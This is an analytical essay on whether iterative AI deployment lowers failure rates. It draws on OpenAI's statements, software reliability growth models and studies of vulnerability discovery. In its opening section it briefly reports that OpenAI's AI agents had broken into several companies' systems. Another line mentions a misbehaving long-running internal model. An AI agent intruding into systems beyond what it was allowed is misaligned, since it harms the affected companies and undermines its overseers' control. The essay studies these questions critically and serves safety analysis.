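# Does iterative public deployment reduce failure rates in AI systems?

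## The claim that deployment makes AI safer, and what it assumes

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of AI systems to users in stages and using what the developer learns from each one to improve it and its successors. OpenAI has made the most explicit case that this makes AI safer, arguing that it lets developers find and fix problems while the stakes are modest. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), ranked the strategy among the most important things the company had figured out. He went further at the DealBook summit in November 2026, saying that facing reality was the only way the company knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times's coverage. OpenAI's AI agents had by then broken into the systems of several companies, and Altman described those incidents as lessons.

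After hearing Altman praise "gradual iterative deployment" at a developers' conference, a contributor to The Hill asked how releasing products repeatedly and gradually was supposed to solve a safety problem. This is a fair objection to the slogan, because releasing a product does not by itself fix it. Some mechanism has to connect release to safety, and OpenAI's longer statements describe one piece by piece.

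### OpenAI's case from 2022 to 2026

In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3, a model that writes text, to outside developers through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs call the model. The main lesson in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) was that the company had guessed wrong about misuse. It had prepared above all for political disinformation, but it ended up stopping hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of things, including spam promotions for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of the model's output because earlier influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk. Academic tests of model safety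 were also a poor match for the misuse OpenAI saw in practice, so it began building its own.

That is good evidence that use turns up things forecasts miss, but much weaker evidence that harm became rarer. OpenAI wrote that its approach had reduced various harms "compared to a more hands-off approach", but it gave no figures and conceded that its internal impact studies had often left it with more questions than answers. The releases were also cautious. GPT-3 began as a private beta, OpenAI limited how much each customer could generate, and it dropped the waiting list only once it was more confident in its ability to catch misuse. "Deployment" in this argument can therefore mean anything from a small trial to a product open to everyone.

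OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) stated the general principle that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It argued that no amount of testing lets a developer predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so the developer should release it to a steadily widening group and keep improving it. It also said that society must have time to adjust to more capable AI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that deploying weaker versions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) first would reduce the number of situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right". The company uses AGI to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

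By early March 2025, OpenAI had tied this claim to a theory of how AI progresses. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expected a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this sense, today's system resembles tomorrow's, and studying today's is the way to make tomorrow's safe. OpenAI therefore concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument depends heavily on this resemblance, and OpenAI itself cautioned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

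Miles Brundage, who was listed first on the 2022 post and was by 2025 a former head of policy research at the company, liked most of the new statement. But *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he objected to the statement's account of the cautious 2019 release of GPT-2. He also objected to what he thought was its burden of proof, which was to "just keep shipping" unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If deployment is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise, nobody has to show that failure rates are falling.

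OpenAI has since qualified the argument without abandoning it. Altman wrote in April 2026 that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) said that the company's experience with a misbehaving long-running model, which it had used only internally, "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". In September its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to slow or stop the development or deployment of systems that the company could not sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, set out a sequence of research in sealed-off environments, then internal deployment under close monitoring, then public release. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for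 limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quoted the statement's demand that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and judged that the statement as a whole amounted to no limits. Demonstrating safeguards before a threshold is a different method from learning about a system's safety after release.

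### Learning, adapting and failing less often

These statements combine three claims: developers learn from use, society adapts, and systems fail less often because developers fix the problems that use reveals.

Any of these can be true without the others. OpenAI clearly learned something about the people who misused GPT-3, but a developer can understand a failure without knowing how to prevent it. A school that rewrites its exams because pupils have chatbots has adapted, but the chatbots make as many mistakes as before. Altman's 2026 restatement relies mostly on adaptation. He argues that society has to contend with each level of capability, understand it and integrate it, which takes time. That may well be right, but it doesn't imply that the systems fail less often.

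The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stated the claim about failure most plainly, in a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the AI company SSI. Patel could not think of another engineering discipline in which people had made the product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. He argued that aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and that bugs in Linux, the widely used operating system, have become much harder to find, mostly because people released these things, noticed the failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why superhuman AI should be different. In the same answer, he combined this claim with another, that gradual access would help people prepare. Sutskever agreed that any plan would include gradual release, but his reason was that people cannot imagine powerful AI until they see it.

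Patel's two examples also measure different things. Crashes per mile is a failure rate, while the difficulty of finding a bug in Linux is a sign of how few flaws remain or how well hidden they are. Failures often become rarer as bugs become harder to find, but not always.

### Flaws, failures and rates

A flaw, or bug, is a defect that can cause a failure, which is an occasion on which the system does something harmful or wrong. For example, a railway ticket machine might have a flaw that makes it return the money but still issue the ticket if a passenger presses "cancel" during printing. Each free ticket is a failure. The flaw can remain in the machine for years without causing a failure if nobody presses the button at that moment. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as a thousand tickets sold or, for other systems, an hour, a mile or a conversation.

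This flaw is also a vulnerability, because an attacker can exploit it. Once a passenger works out the trick and starts travelling free on purpose, the failure rate jumps, even though the software hasn't changed. To remove the flaw, the engineers would patch the software by adding a check that blocks cancellation once printing has begun.

The number of failures can grow while the failure rate falls, because the total is the rate multiplied by the amount of use. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and fails in 2 of every 1,000, which makes 2,000 failures a day. If its developer halves the rate to 1 in 1,000 and use grows tenfold, there are 10,000 failures a day, five times as many. The total falls only when the rate falls by a larger factor than use grows. The rate helps someone decide whether to trust the next answer, but the people who clean up after failures have to deal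 with the total. Neither number measures how bad each failure is, so a developer could halve the rate by removing trivial errors and leave the dangerous ones in place.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. That leaves 18% of the original rate, so if the share of users making such requests stayed the same, the total number of such responses would return to its earlier level once use grew about 5.6 times.

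The company also reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, but this figure can't be converted into a failure rate without knowing how often GPT-3.5 was factual. If GPT-3.5 was factual 50% of the time, a 40% improvement would bring GPT-4 to 70% and cut errors from 50% to 30%. If GPT-3.5 was factual 70% of the time, the same improvement would bring GPT-4 to 98% and cut errors from 30% to 2%.

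Still, the accuracy figure is the closest OpenAI came in these statements to a measured case for deployment, because the company said a main source of data for the improvement was answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback. GPT-4 was also a new and more capable model, and OpenAI had spent more than six months making it safer before releasing it. A better test would hold the model fixed and vary only the feedback from users.

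### The six premises

In Patel's version of the argument, people notice failures and correct them, and the system becomes more robust. The full argument needs six premises. The first five together imply that the failure rate will fall, and the sixth makes that a reason to deploy. The premises can be true for one kind of failure, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, but false for another, such as one caused by a deliberate attack.

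1. Flaws form a limited stock. Repair can run a supply down only if the supply is finite, or so large a part of the trouble comes from a few flaws that the rest hardly matter. Evidence against this would be a discovery curve, the running total of flaws found plotted against search effort, that keeps climbing just as steeply after years of repair.

2. Use reveals the flaws that matter. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports this for the misuse it caught. In the same post, though, OpenAI asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect, and no count of detected incidents can answer that. The premise would be in trouble if serious flaws survived long periods of heavy use without anyone noticing them, or if they caused failures only in conditions that ordinary use never produces.

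3. People report the flaws that use reveals, and developers fix them. Neither half is automatic. The passenger with the free ticket has every reason to keep quiet, and OpenAI admitted that it had been slower to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. Known flaws that stay open for months, or the same failure returning in release after release, would count against it.

4. Fixes remove flaws without adding as many. Engineers call a new or returning failure that comes from an attempted improvement a regression. If updates often made other failures more common, or stopped the reported example while close variants of it still worked, this premise would fail.

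5. The system changes slowly enough for the stock to fall. A developer who replaces the whole system every few months may be bringing in new flaws faster than users can find the old ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that description. Developers have seen the problem too. In a talk at Stanford, STVP's *Responsible AI deployment* (2024), the speaker said that more capable models would call for smaller and more frequent releases than a major update every couple of years, and added that it was "not super obvious to us yet how to do that". The evidence to look for is new kinds of failure that arrive with each more capable model, as fast as developers repair the old ones or faster.

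6. The harm done while learning is smaller than the harm avoided. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about risks from AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" in his comments to Nolan, and argued that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. Altman's reply to worries of this kind, as reported by Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, is that the benefits of AI far outweigh the misuse, scams and hacks. That answers a different question. A technology can be worth having on balance even if releasing it early caused more harm than the lessons prevented, and the proper comparison is with learning the same lessons some other way. OpenAI has accepted that the balance could tip, in which case it would "significantly change" its plans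 for continuous deployment. One irreversible failure worse than everything the later fixes prevent would refute the premise, and so would evidence that private testing could have found the same flaws at less cost to the public.

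## How fixing found bugs lowers a failure rate

Since the early 1970s, engineers have used mathematical models to study the kind of progress through repair that Patel describes. They call it reliability growth, meaning the fall in a system's failure rate as developers remove the flaws that use or testing reveals. Engineers assume most of the six premises when they build these models, so they can't use the models to show that those premises are true. They can use them to calculate how much a system would improve if the premises were true, which depends heavily on how often each remaining flaw causes a failure.

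### One flaw, then many

If a flaw causes failures at random moments, on average λ times per hour of use, the probability that it causes none in t hours is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A flaw that fails on average once in 1,000 hours therefore has a 37% chance of going unnoticed for the first 1,000 hours and a 5% chance for the first 3,000.

Suppose the developer removes the flaw as soon as it causes a failure. After t hours it is either gone, and adds nothing to the failure rate, or still there, and adds λ. On average it adds λ·exp(−λt). If flaw i has rate λi, the expected failure rate of the whole system after t hours of use is the sum of these contributions:

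Σ λi·exp(−λi·t)

*Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) showed that several well-known models are versions of this sum with different assumptions about the rates. The simplest, the Jelinski–Moranda model, gives all n flaws the same rate λ, so the sum becomes nλ·exp(−λt). Each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount, and the expected rate falls towards zero by a constant percentage per hour. If ten flaws each cause 0.1 failures per 1,000 hours, the system starts with one failure per 1,000 hours. After 50,000 hours of use and repair, the expected rate is about one failure per 150,000 hours.

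The formula holds only if flaws cause failures independently of each other, people keep using the system the same way, and every fix works without adding a new flaw. Miller expected real software to meet these conditions only approximately. At a NASA laboratory, G. E. Migneault had already seen a program with two bugs fail more often than the bugs' separate failure rates would predict.

### Why the curve flattens

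The most optimistic assumption in the Jelinski–Moranda model is that every flaw causes failures at the same rate. Suppose there are 1,000 rare flaws in addition to the ten common ones, and each rare flaw causes 0.0001 failures per 1,000 hours, or one in 10 million hours. The common flaws contribute 1.0 failures per 1,000 hours and the rare ones 0.1, for a starting rate of 1.1.

| Hours of use | Expected failures per 1,000 hours | Expected flaws found, out of 1,010 |
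|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.468 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 0.106 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 0.095 | 59 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.061 | 403 |

The failure rate falls by 90% in the first 50,000 hours of use. By then the developer has found nearly all of the common flaws and about five of the rare ones, only about 15 in total. The next 450,000 hours lower the rate by only another 10%, so anyone who extrapolated from the early record would badly overestimate how safe the system would become.

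Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the flaws that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers remove them first. The remaining flaws take longer to find, and removing one lowers the failure rate less. In their example from the testing of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Making that time 3.7 times as long took nearly twelve times as much total running time.

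The hours in these calculations are total hours across every copy of a system. In the two-population example, halving the failure rate that the rare flaws cause takes about 6.9 million hours, which is nearly 800 years on one machine but about seven hours on a million machines. No small trial can accumulate hours that quickly. But a large deployment has this advantage only if reports reach the developer and the developer can work out what caused a failure that most users will never see.

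### Very rare faults in real software

Experiments confirm that different bugs can cause failures at very different rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, reproduces data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan on repairing programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on 0.26% after three. Three more repairs lowered the rate only to 0.08%. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) reports that engineers at Siemens saw a related pattern. The failure rates of different faults formed a geometric sequence, with each rate a fixed fraction of the one before.

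The best-known data come from Adams's 1984 study of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Littlewood and Strigini reported that about a third of the faults in the study caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. The rare flaws in the worked example cause failures more often, about once in 1,140 years. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from removing a small number of frequent faults that users met early. Fixes can also introduce errors, so removing a fault that a customer will probably never meet may do more harm than good.

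In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), Brady, Anderson and Ball tried to explain why large systems improve so slowly. They argued that over a wide range the probability that the next test fails is roughly k/t, where t is the number of tests so far and k is a constant for the system. This probability falls much more slowly than the exponential decline in the Jelinski–Moranda model.

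The 1/t curve appears if flaws are spread evenly across tenfold bands of rarity, so that about as many cause a failure once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as once in 10,000 to 100,000. After t tests, most flaws that cause failures much more often than once in t tests have been fixed, and much rarer flaws cause few failures. Most remaining failures come from flaws that each cause one about once in t tests. As testing continues, the flaws in this group become rarer but their number stays about the same, so the overall failure rate falls roughly as 1/t. Brady and colleagues found that Adams's measurements matched this even spread at the rarer end.

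Under this rule, each tenfold cut in the failure rate requires a tenfold increase in the system's total use. A developer whose chatbot has had a million conversations would need ten million to cut its failure rate to a tenth, and a hundred million to cut it to a hundredth. A very popular product can reach such numbers, but it has to stay much the same while the use accumulates.

Brady and colleagues derived the 1/t rule as an approximation for systems that have had many more tests than they had bugs at the start, but far fewer than they have possible inputs. The command and control system improved more slowly than 1/t over the period in the data. The two-population system also improves more slowly than 1/t for a long stretch, because it has no flaws of intermediate rarity. Researchers disagree about how failure rates are distributed across real flaws. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using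 a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cited evidence that a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fits the IBM data better than the power law Adams had used.

Bishop and Bloomfield had already published a result in 1996 that avoids this dispute, because it holds for any mix of rates. After t hours, a flaw with rate λ adds an expected λ·exp(−λt) to the system's failure rate. This contribution is largest when λ equals 1/t, where it is 1/(e·t). So if a system starts with N flaws, its expected failure rate after t hours can't exceed N/(e·t). For the two-population system at 50,000 hours, this bound is 7.4 failures per 1,000 hours, about 70 times the true figure. At 10 million hours, when λ for the rare flaws equals 1/t, the bound is 0.0372 failures per 1,000 hours and the true figure is 0.0368.

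This guarantee of progress is probably the best mathematical support for fixing faults found through use. But it holds only if N is finite, the pattern of use stays stable, and the developer detects and corrects every fault the first time it causes a failure, without affecting the other faults.

Even when the assumptions hold, it can be hard to tell from the failure record whether a system is improving at all. *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) presents a simulated record of roughly 50 failures. Two curves fit it about equally well, one with a constant failure rate and one with a rate that halves over the period. Miller had generated the data from a process with no improvement. The two curves' predictions for the number of new failures over the next period of equal length differ by a factor of nearly two.

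### Why ordinary use protects poorly against attackers

Each λ describes a flaw under one pattern of use, so a rare flaw can become common if that pattern changes. Brady and colleagues warned that a tester's results are a poor guide to how software will perform for customers who use it differently. They also observed that when a debugging team passes its tested software to another tester, important bugs often turn up quickly. They compared this with Murphy's law, because in their model debugging removes the smallest number of bugs that lets the software pass its tests and leaves the rest for someone else to trigger.

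An attacker is an extreme case of a user with different habits. A flaw that needs a bizarre sequence of inputs might cause one accidental failure in 10 million hours, but someone who knows the sequence can trigger it every time. After 50,000 hours, the two-population system is ten times as reliable for its ordinary users, but an attacker who can use any flaw, however rare, still has about 995 of the original 1,010 to choose from.

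*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) shows that fixing bugs as they are found can turn out badly even for a defender with vast resources. It assumes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each causing a failure once in a billion hours. A part-time attacker can test for only 1,000 hours a year, while the defender has 10 million hours of testing from his own staff, commercial laboratories and allied governments.

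Anderson wrote that Paddy finds one bug in the first year while Brian finds 100,000, and that there is a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug. The paper's own assumptions give smaller numbers for Brian. A million bugs that each cause one failure per billion hours together cause one failure per 1,000 hours, so Paddy does find about one bug a year, but Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total. The chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is therefore about 1% after one year and about 9.5% after ten, whereas Anderson had Brian finding it by then. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument, because after ten years Paddy has found about ten bugs and Brian, with ten thousand times as much testing, has missed about nine of them.

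The example favours the attacker by assuming that every bug matters for security and that all bugs are equally easy to find. If only 1% of bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers to find one useful bug a year, which is still far less effort than Brian's. The second assumption matters more. If some bugs are much easier to find, both sides will tend to find those first, and Brian will know about more of the bugs Paddy finds. We need data to determine how often real searchers find the same flaw and whether years of patching have reduced the supply of vulnerabilities.

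Anderson also described two ways to deal with bugs without waiting for use to reveal them one by one. A single change, such as a better compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run), might remove a whole class of bugs at once. Or engineers could make the security-critical part of a system small enough to find all the bugs in it, although Anderson doubted that software companies had much incentive to do so.

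### How much testing it takes to confirm a low failure rate

A system can also be very reliable without anyone being able to show it. Suppose a developer runs n independent tests, chosen to represent real use, and sees no failures. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is about exp(−np). Miller calculated from this that the developer can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, and 99% confident that it is below 4.6/n.

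A widely used product can quickly collect enough evidence to demonstrate a moderate failure rate. To be 95% confident that a chatbot fails in fewer than one in a million conversations, its developer needs about 3 million conversations in a row without a failure, which a service with a million conversations a day collects in three days. Checking them all is harder, because a failure that nobody recognises counts as a success. To show a rate below one in a billion, the same service would need more than eight years, and the developer couldn't change the model in the meantime. Similar arithmetic determines how many miles a self-driving car has to drive to demonstrate that it is safe.

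Safety engineers for passenger aircraft set targets of this kind. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also asked whether a reliability growth model could shorten the testing by projecting the trend from earlier repairs. Under the model, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for the program whose failure rate had dropped sharply in Nagel and Skrivan's experiment. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

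Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence should update. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of lasting another 1,000. To give it even odds of lasting another billion hours, the observer would need to see it run for a billion hours without failing. Less evidence would be enough only if the observer started with strong grounds for confidence.

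Fixes and new versions make it harder to justify confidence in a system. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, so a safety-critical system needs new evidence of reliability after each fix. They also considered whether past success with the same methods justifies trust in a new product. If an observer starts from ignorance and sees n successes in n attempts, the probability of another success is (n+1)/(n+2). Five good releases would therefore justify about 86% confidence in the sixth, and only if the sixth resembles the other five. OpenAI's argument for learning from successive models relies on this kind of resemblance, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

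They did accept that some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable, and that statistics from very many copies in use can show this. Their example was the Bell telephone system, whose switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. So wide deployment can provide evidence that laboratory testing can't, but only after people have come to depend on the system.

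Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster and cheaper computers had made it feasible to simulate much longer tests, but it was still unclear whether the simulation and the program that judges its results could be trusted. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no system could be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

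They thought engineers could choose not to deploy a system whose requirements lie beyond that limit, deploy it with limited confidence, or openly set a looser requirement for its early period of use. A looser requirement would make deployment a social and political decision about acceptable risk. A developer who releases an AI system partly to find out how safe it is has made that decision, even if no one has stated the requirement.

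## Whether patching has reduced the supply of vulnerabilities

If flaws form a limited stock (premise 1) and patching is using it up, people should find new vulnerabilities less and less often. Nobody can count the flaws in a large program directly, but since the 1990s public databases have recorded the vulnerabilities people find in widely used software. Researchers have been looking for a decline for two decades, with mixed results.

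### Rescorla's case against looking

The usual argument for hunting vulnerabilities is that well-meaning researchers should find them before criminals do. In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla pointed out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that this also helps attackers, because a published fix reveals the hole to all of them and many people are slow to install it.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and can either disclose it or keep quiet. Disclosure leads to attacks on unpatched machines, at a cost of Cpub. Silence costs nothing unless a criminal finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing Cpriv, and then the flaw becomes public anyway. So disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

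p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

If the secret attacks would do a fifth as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 83%.

The size of the stock matters because it determines p. If researchers and criminals draw flaws at random from an enormous stock, a criminal will almost never draw the one that a researcher has just fixed. Patching then exposes users who are slow to patch and leaves criminals with nearly as many other flaws as before. Rescorla thought disclosure was hard to justify even if the stock was limited and criminals would eventually find everything in it, because most people would rather suffer the same harm later. If future harm is discounted at 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if a flaw that criminals find first does at least 12% more damage than a disclosed one. At a discount rate of 12%, the figure is 52%.

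To find out whether the stock of vulnerabilities was shrinking, Rescorla used a US government database called ICAT. He counted the vulnerabilities people found in each quarter after the release of Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None of the four operating systems showed a statistically significant trend. He then grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by the year in which they first appeared in released software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

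He concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant discovery rate from the data, which is weaker than finding that the rate was constant. The four programs had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each, too few to draw firm conclusions from. In the best-fitting exponential curve for Red Hat, the discovery rate halves about every 20 months, which would be rapid progress, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate. The curve for Solaris has a half-life of more than eight years, and the trend line for Windows NT slopes slightly upwards. These results are compatible with fast depletion in some programs and none in others.

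When Rescorla pooled all the vulnerabilities, he did find a downward trend. He gave its half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another (the fitted exponential implies 2.8). He considered this the most optimistic reading because the pool necessarily had too few old flaws. For example, data that end in 2003 can't include a five-year-old flaw in a program released in 2000. Among flaws rated highly severe, depletion was slightly slower.

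Part of this argument applies poorly to AI. Rescorla accepted that the calculation changes if a company can fix flaws without disclosing them or install patches automatically, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can do both. But his doubt about whether fixing flaws reduces the number that remain applies to any system.

### OpenBSD's old code

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment argued that the ICAT database was unsuitable for this purpose. People who report a flaw often test only the latest version of a program, so the database can make an old flaw look new. Its discovery dates could also be wrong by months. He instead studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first and keep a public record of every change to the code. For each vulnerability, he traced the dates when developers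 wrote and fixed the faulty lines.

Ozment counted 39 vulnerabilities that were present in version 2.2 at its release in December 1997 and were discovered in the next 30 months. He fitted ten reliability growth models to the monthly counts, and two fit acceptably. Their estimates of the number of flaws remaining were about 4 and about 11. He warned that models that assume no depletion might fit as well.

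The estimates were much too low. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) extended the study to 7.5 years and 15 versions, starting from version 2.3 in May 1998. In the four half-yearly release periods up to mid-2000, developers fixed 5, 11, 6 and 5 flaws that dated from version 2.3 or earlier. Ozment's first study ended there, after what looked like a peak and a decline, but developers fixed 12 more in each of the next two periods. Altogether, 60 more of these old flaws were found after the first study's window closed. The second study used more databases and started from a release six months later, so the two counts aren't exactly comparable, but these differences can't explain a gap between 11 and 60. Ozment added a note to the 2005 paper asking readers to use the newer analysis, because depletion had started later and was slower than he had first estimated.

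The number of old flaws reported still fell, from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The decline was statistically significant by the end of year six. A fitted model estimated that the expected time between reports rose from 20 days at the start of the study to about 42 days at the end. Progress was slow, though, as half of the reported old flaws had lasted at least 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3.

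Ozment and Schechter also estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found. I distrust figures like this because the 2005 estimates failed.

That estimate comes from Musa's logarithmic model, the only one of seven models that fitted. In the model's standard form, the total number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of time and has no upper limit, so there is no final total from which to calculate a percentage. The discovery rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, the same slow decline that Brady and colleagues predicted for large systems.

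OpenBSD was also a favourable case. Its developers had audited the whole system before the study began, and Ozment and Schechter chose it because a failure to find improvement there would have suggested that other software was not improving either. The improvement they found is much weaker evidence about software whose developers search less thoroughly for vulnerabilities.

### New code refills the stock

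At least 61% of the lines in the last version Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first, version 2.3. Of the 140 reported vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) dated from version 2.3 or earlier, and later changes introduced the other 53. The new code was no safer than the old. In versions 2.4 to 3.0, which had all been out for at least four years, people found about 6.2 vulnerabilities per million new or altered lines within four years of release, compared with 5.8 per million lines in version 2.3.

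Suppose programmers add 100 vulnerabilities to a product every year, and each lasts an average of four years before someone finds and fixes it. The stock settles at 400, whatever its original size, and people go on finding 100 a year indefinitely. Patching helps, because without it the stock would grow by 100 every year, but the discovery curve never flattens. So a steady rate of discovery is evidence of an inexhaustible stock only if the code has stayed the same.

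This makes it hard to draw conclusions about premise 1 from Neuhaus and Plattner's *Software Security Economics* (2012). They counted the changes developers made to fix vulnerabilities, both old and new, in Mozilla's software, which includes the Firefox browser, and in two server programs, Apache httpd and Tomcat. The rate of fixes was roughly flat for httpd from 2007. It rose for Tomcat, but they could link only 21 of Tomcat's 89 recorded vulnerabilities to a fix, so that trend is based on very little data. For Mozilla the rate fell by 93%, but probably because developers had moved their work to a different code repository. Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that easily fixable vulnerabilities didn't seem to be running out.

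Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, separated old code from new. They collected 263 vulnerabilities from 22 years of OpenBSD, ending in 2020, and 1,630 from nine years of Firefox. In both products, the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over successive releases, but the number per line of newly added code fluctuated without clearly improving. They concluded that the products were getting safer but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code.

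Part of the fall comes from the method, which counts only the flaws found by 2020. Searchers had had 22 years to find flaws in the 1998 release but only months for the latest. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that the most recent releases might look better than they were. The problem probably affects earlier releases too, because by their estimate a tenth of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities lasted more than seven years.

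*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how long flaws last. It estimated the lifetimes of vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, using 5,914 entries from the public CVE catalogue. The average lifetime was about four years, and project averages ranged from two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to almost nine in the network tool tcpdump. The overall average was rising by about 43 days a year.

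Alexopoulos and colleagues thought that developers were probably adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them, and that the flaws were probably ageing along with the code. The average lifetime would also have risen if developers had nearly stopped adding vulnerabilities, because most of those left to fix would be old. But the distribution of lifetimes would then have changed shape, and it stayed exponential as lifetimes grew longer.

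Alexopoulos and colleagues did find that vulnerable code was younger on average than the code around it, and that the gap was growing in some projects, including Chromium. This suggests that the oldest parts of a program do mature, and that code beyond a certain age might eventually contain few vulnerabilities. It could also mean that people had stopped searching the oldest code, although the researchers doubted that searchers treat old and very old code so differently.

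### Counting flaws without counting the search

A better test is to track discoveries in code that doesn't change. The "stable" releases of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, come close, because they receive important fixes but few new features. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured an average flaw lifetime of four years elsewhere. If flaws in a stable release had the same average lifetime, and people searched equally hard throughout, the discovery rate would halve in a little under three years.

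Two studies of Debian did not find that decline. *M-STAR* (2018) examined a stable release and two long-established packages, PHP and OpenJDK, and found a fairly steady rate of vulnerabilities with signs of an increase. In *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2020) analysed several Debian versions and found no clear evidence that fixing bugs reduced the rate at which people found new ones, even in stable releases. They compared fixing bugs to chopping pieces off the top of an iceberg.

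None of these studies measured how much effort people put into searching. The number of vulnerabilities found in a month is roughly the number of hours people spend searching multiplied by the number they find per hour, and only the hourly rate depends on how many vulnerabilities remain. If that number halves while search effort doubles, the monthly count stays the same despite the improvement. The count can also fall without any improvement, because people lose interest in a product and search less.

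OpenBSD vulnerability reports fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, but the change in yield per hour depends on how long people spent searching. If searchers spent the same number of hours in both halves, the yield per hour fell by about half. If they spent twice as many in the second half, it fell by about three-quarters, and if they spent half as many, it hardly fell. Ozment and Schechter said they had no data on the number of searchers, their hours or their skill. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what he was trying to explain.

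There is good reason to think that effort varies a lot. Reliability growth models predict the most failures just after release, but Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found a quiet "honeymoon" at the start of the period between a product's release and the disclosure of its fourth vulnerability. Clark, Blaze and Smith wrote in *Blood in the Water* that attackers took considerably longer to make their first discoveries than later ones, even though the first flaws were presumably the easiest to find. This is probably because attackers need time to learn how a new product works. Clark and colleagues concluded that factors outside the software affected the discovery rate much more than the software's quality did. A quiet few months after a release is therefore weak evidence that the product is safe.

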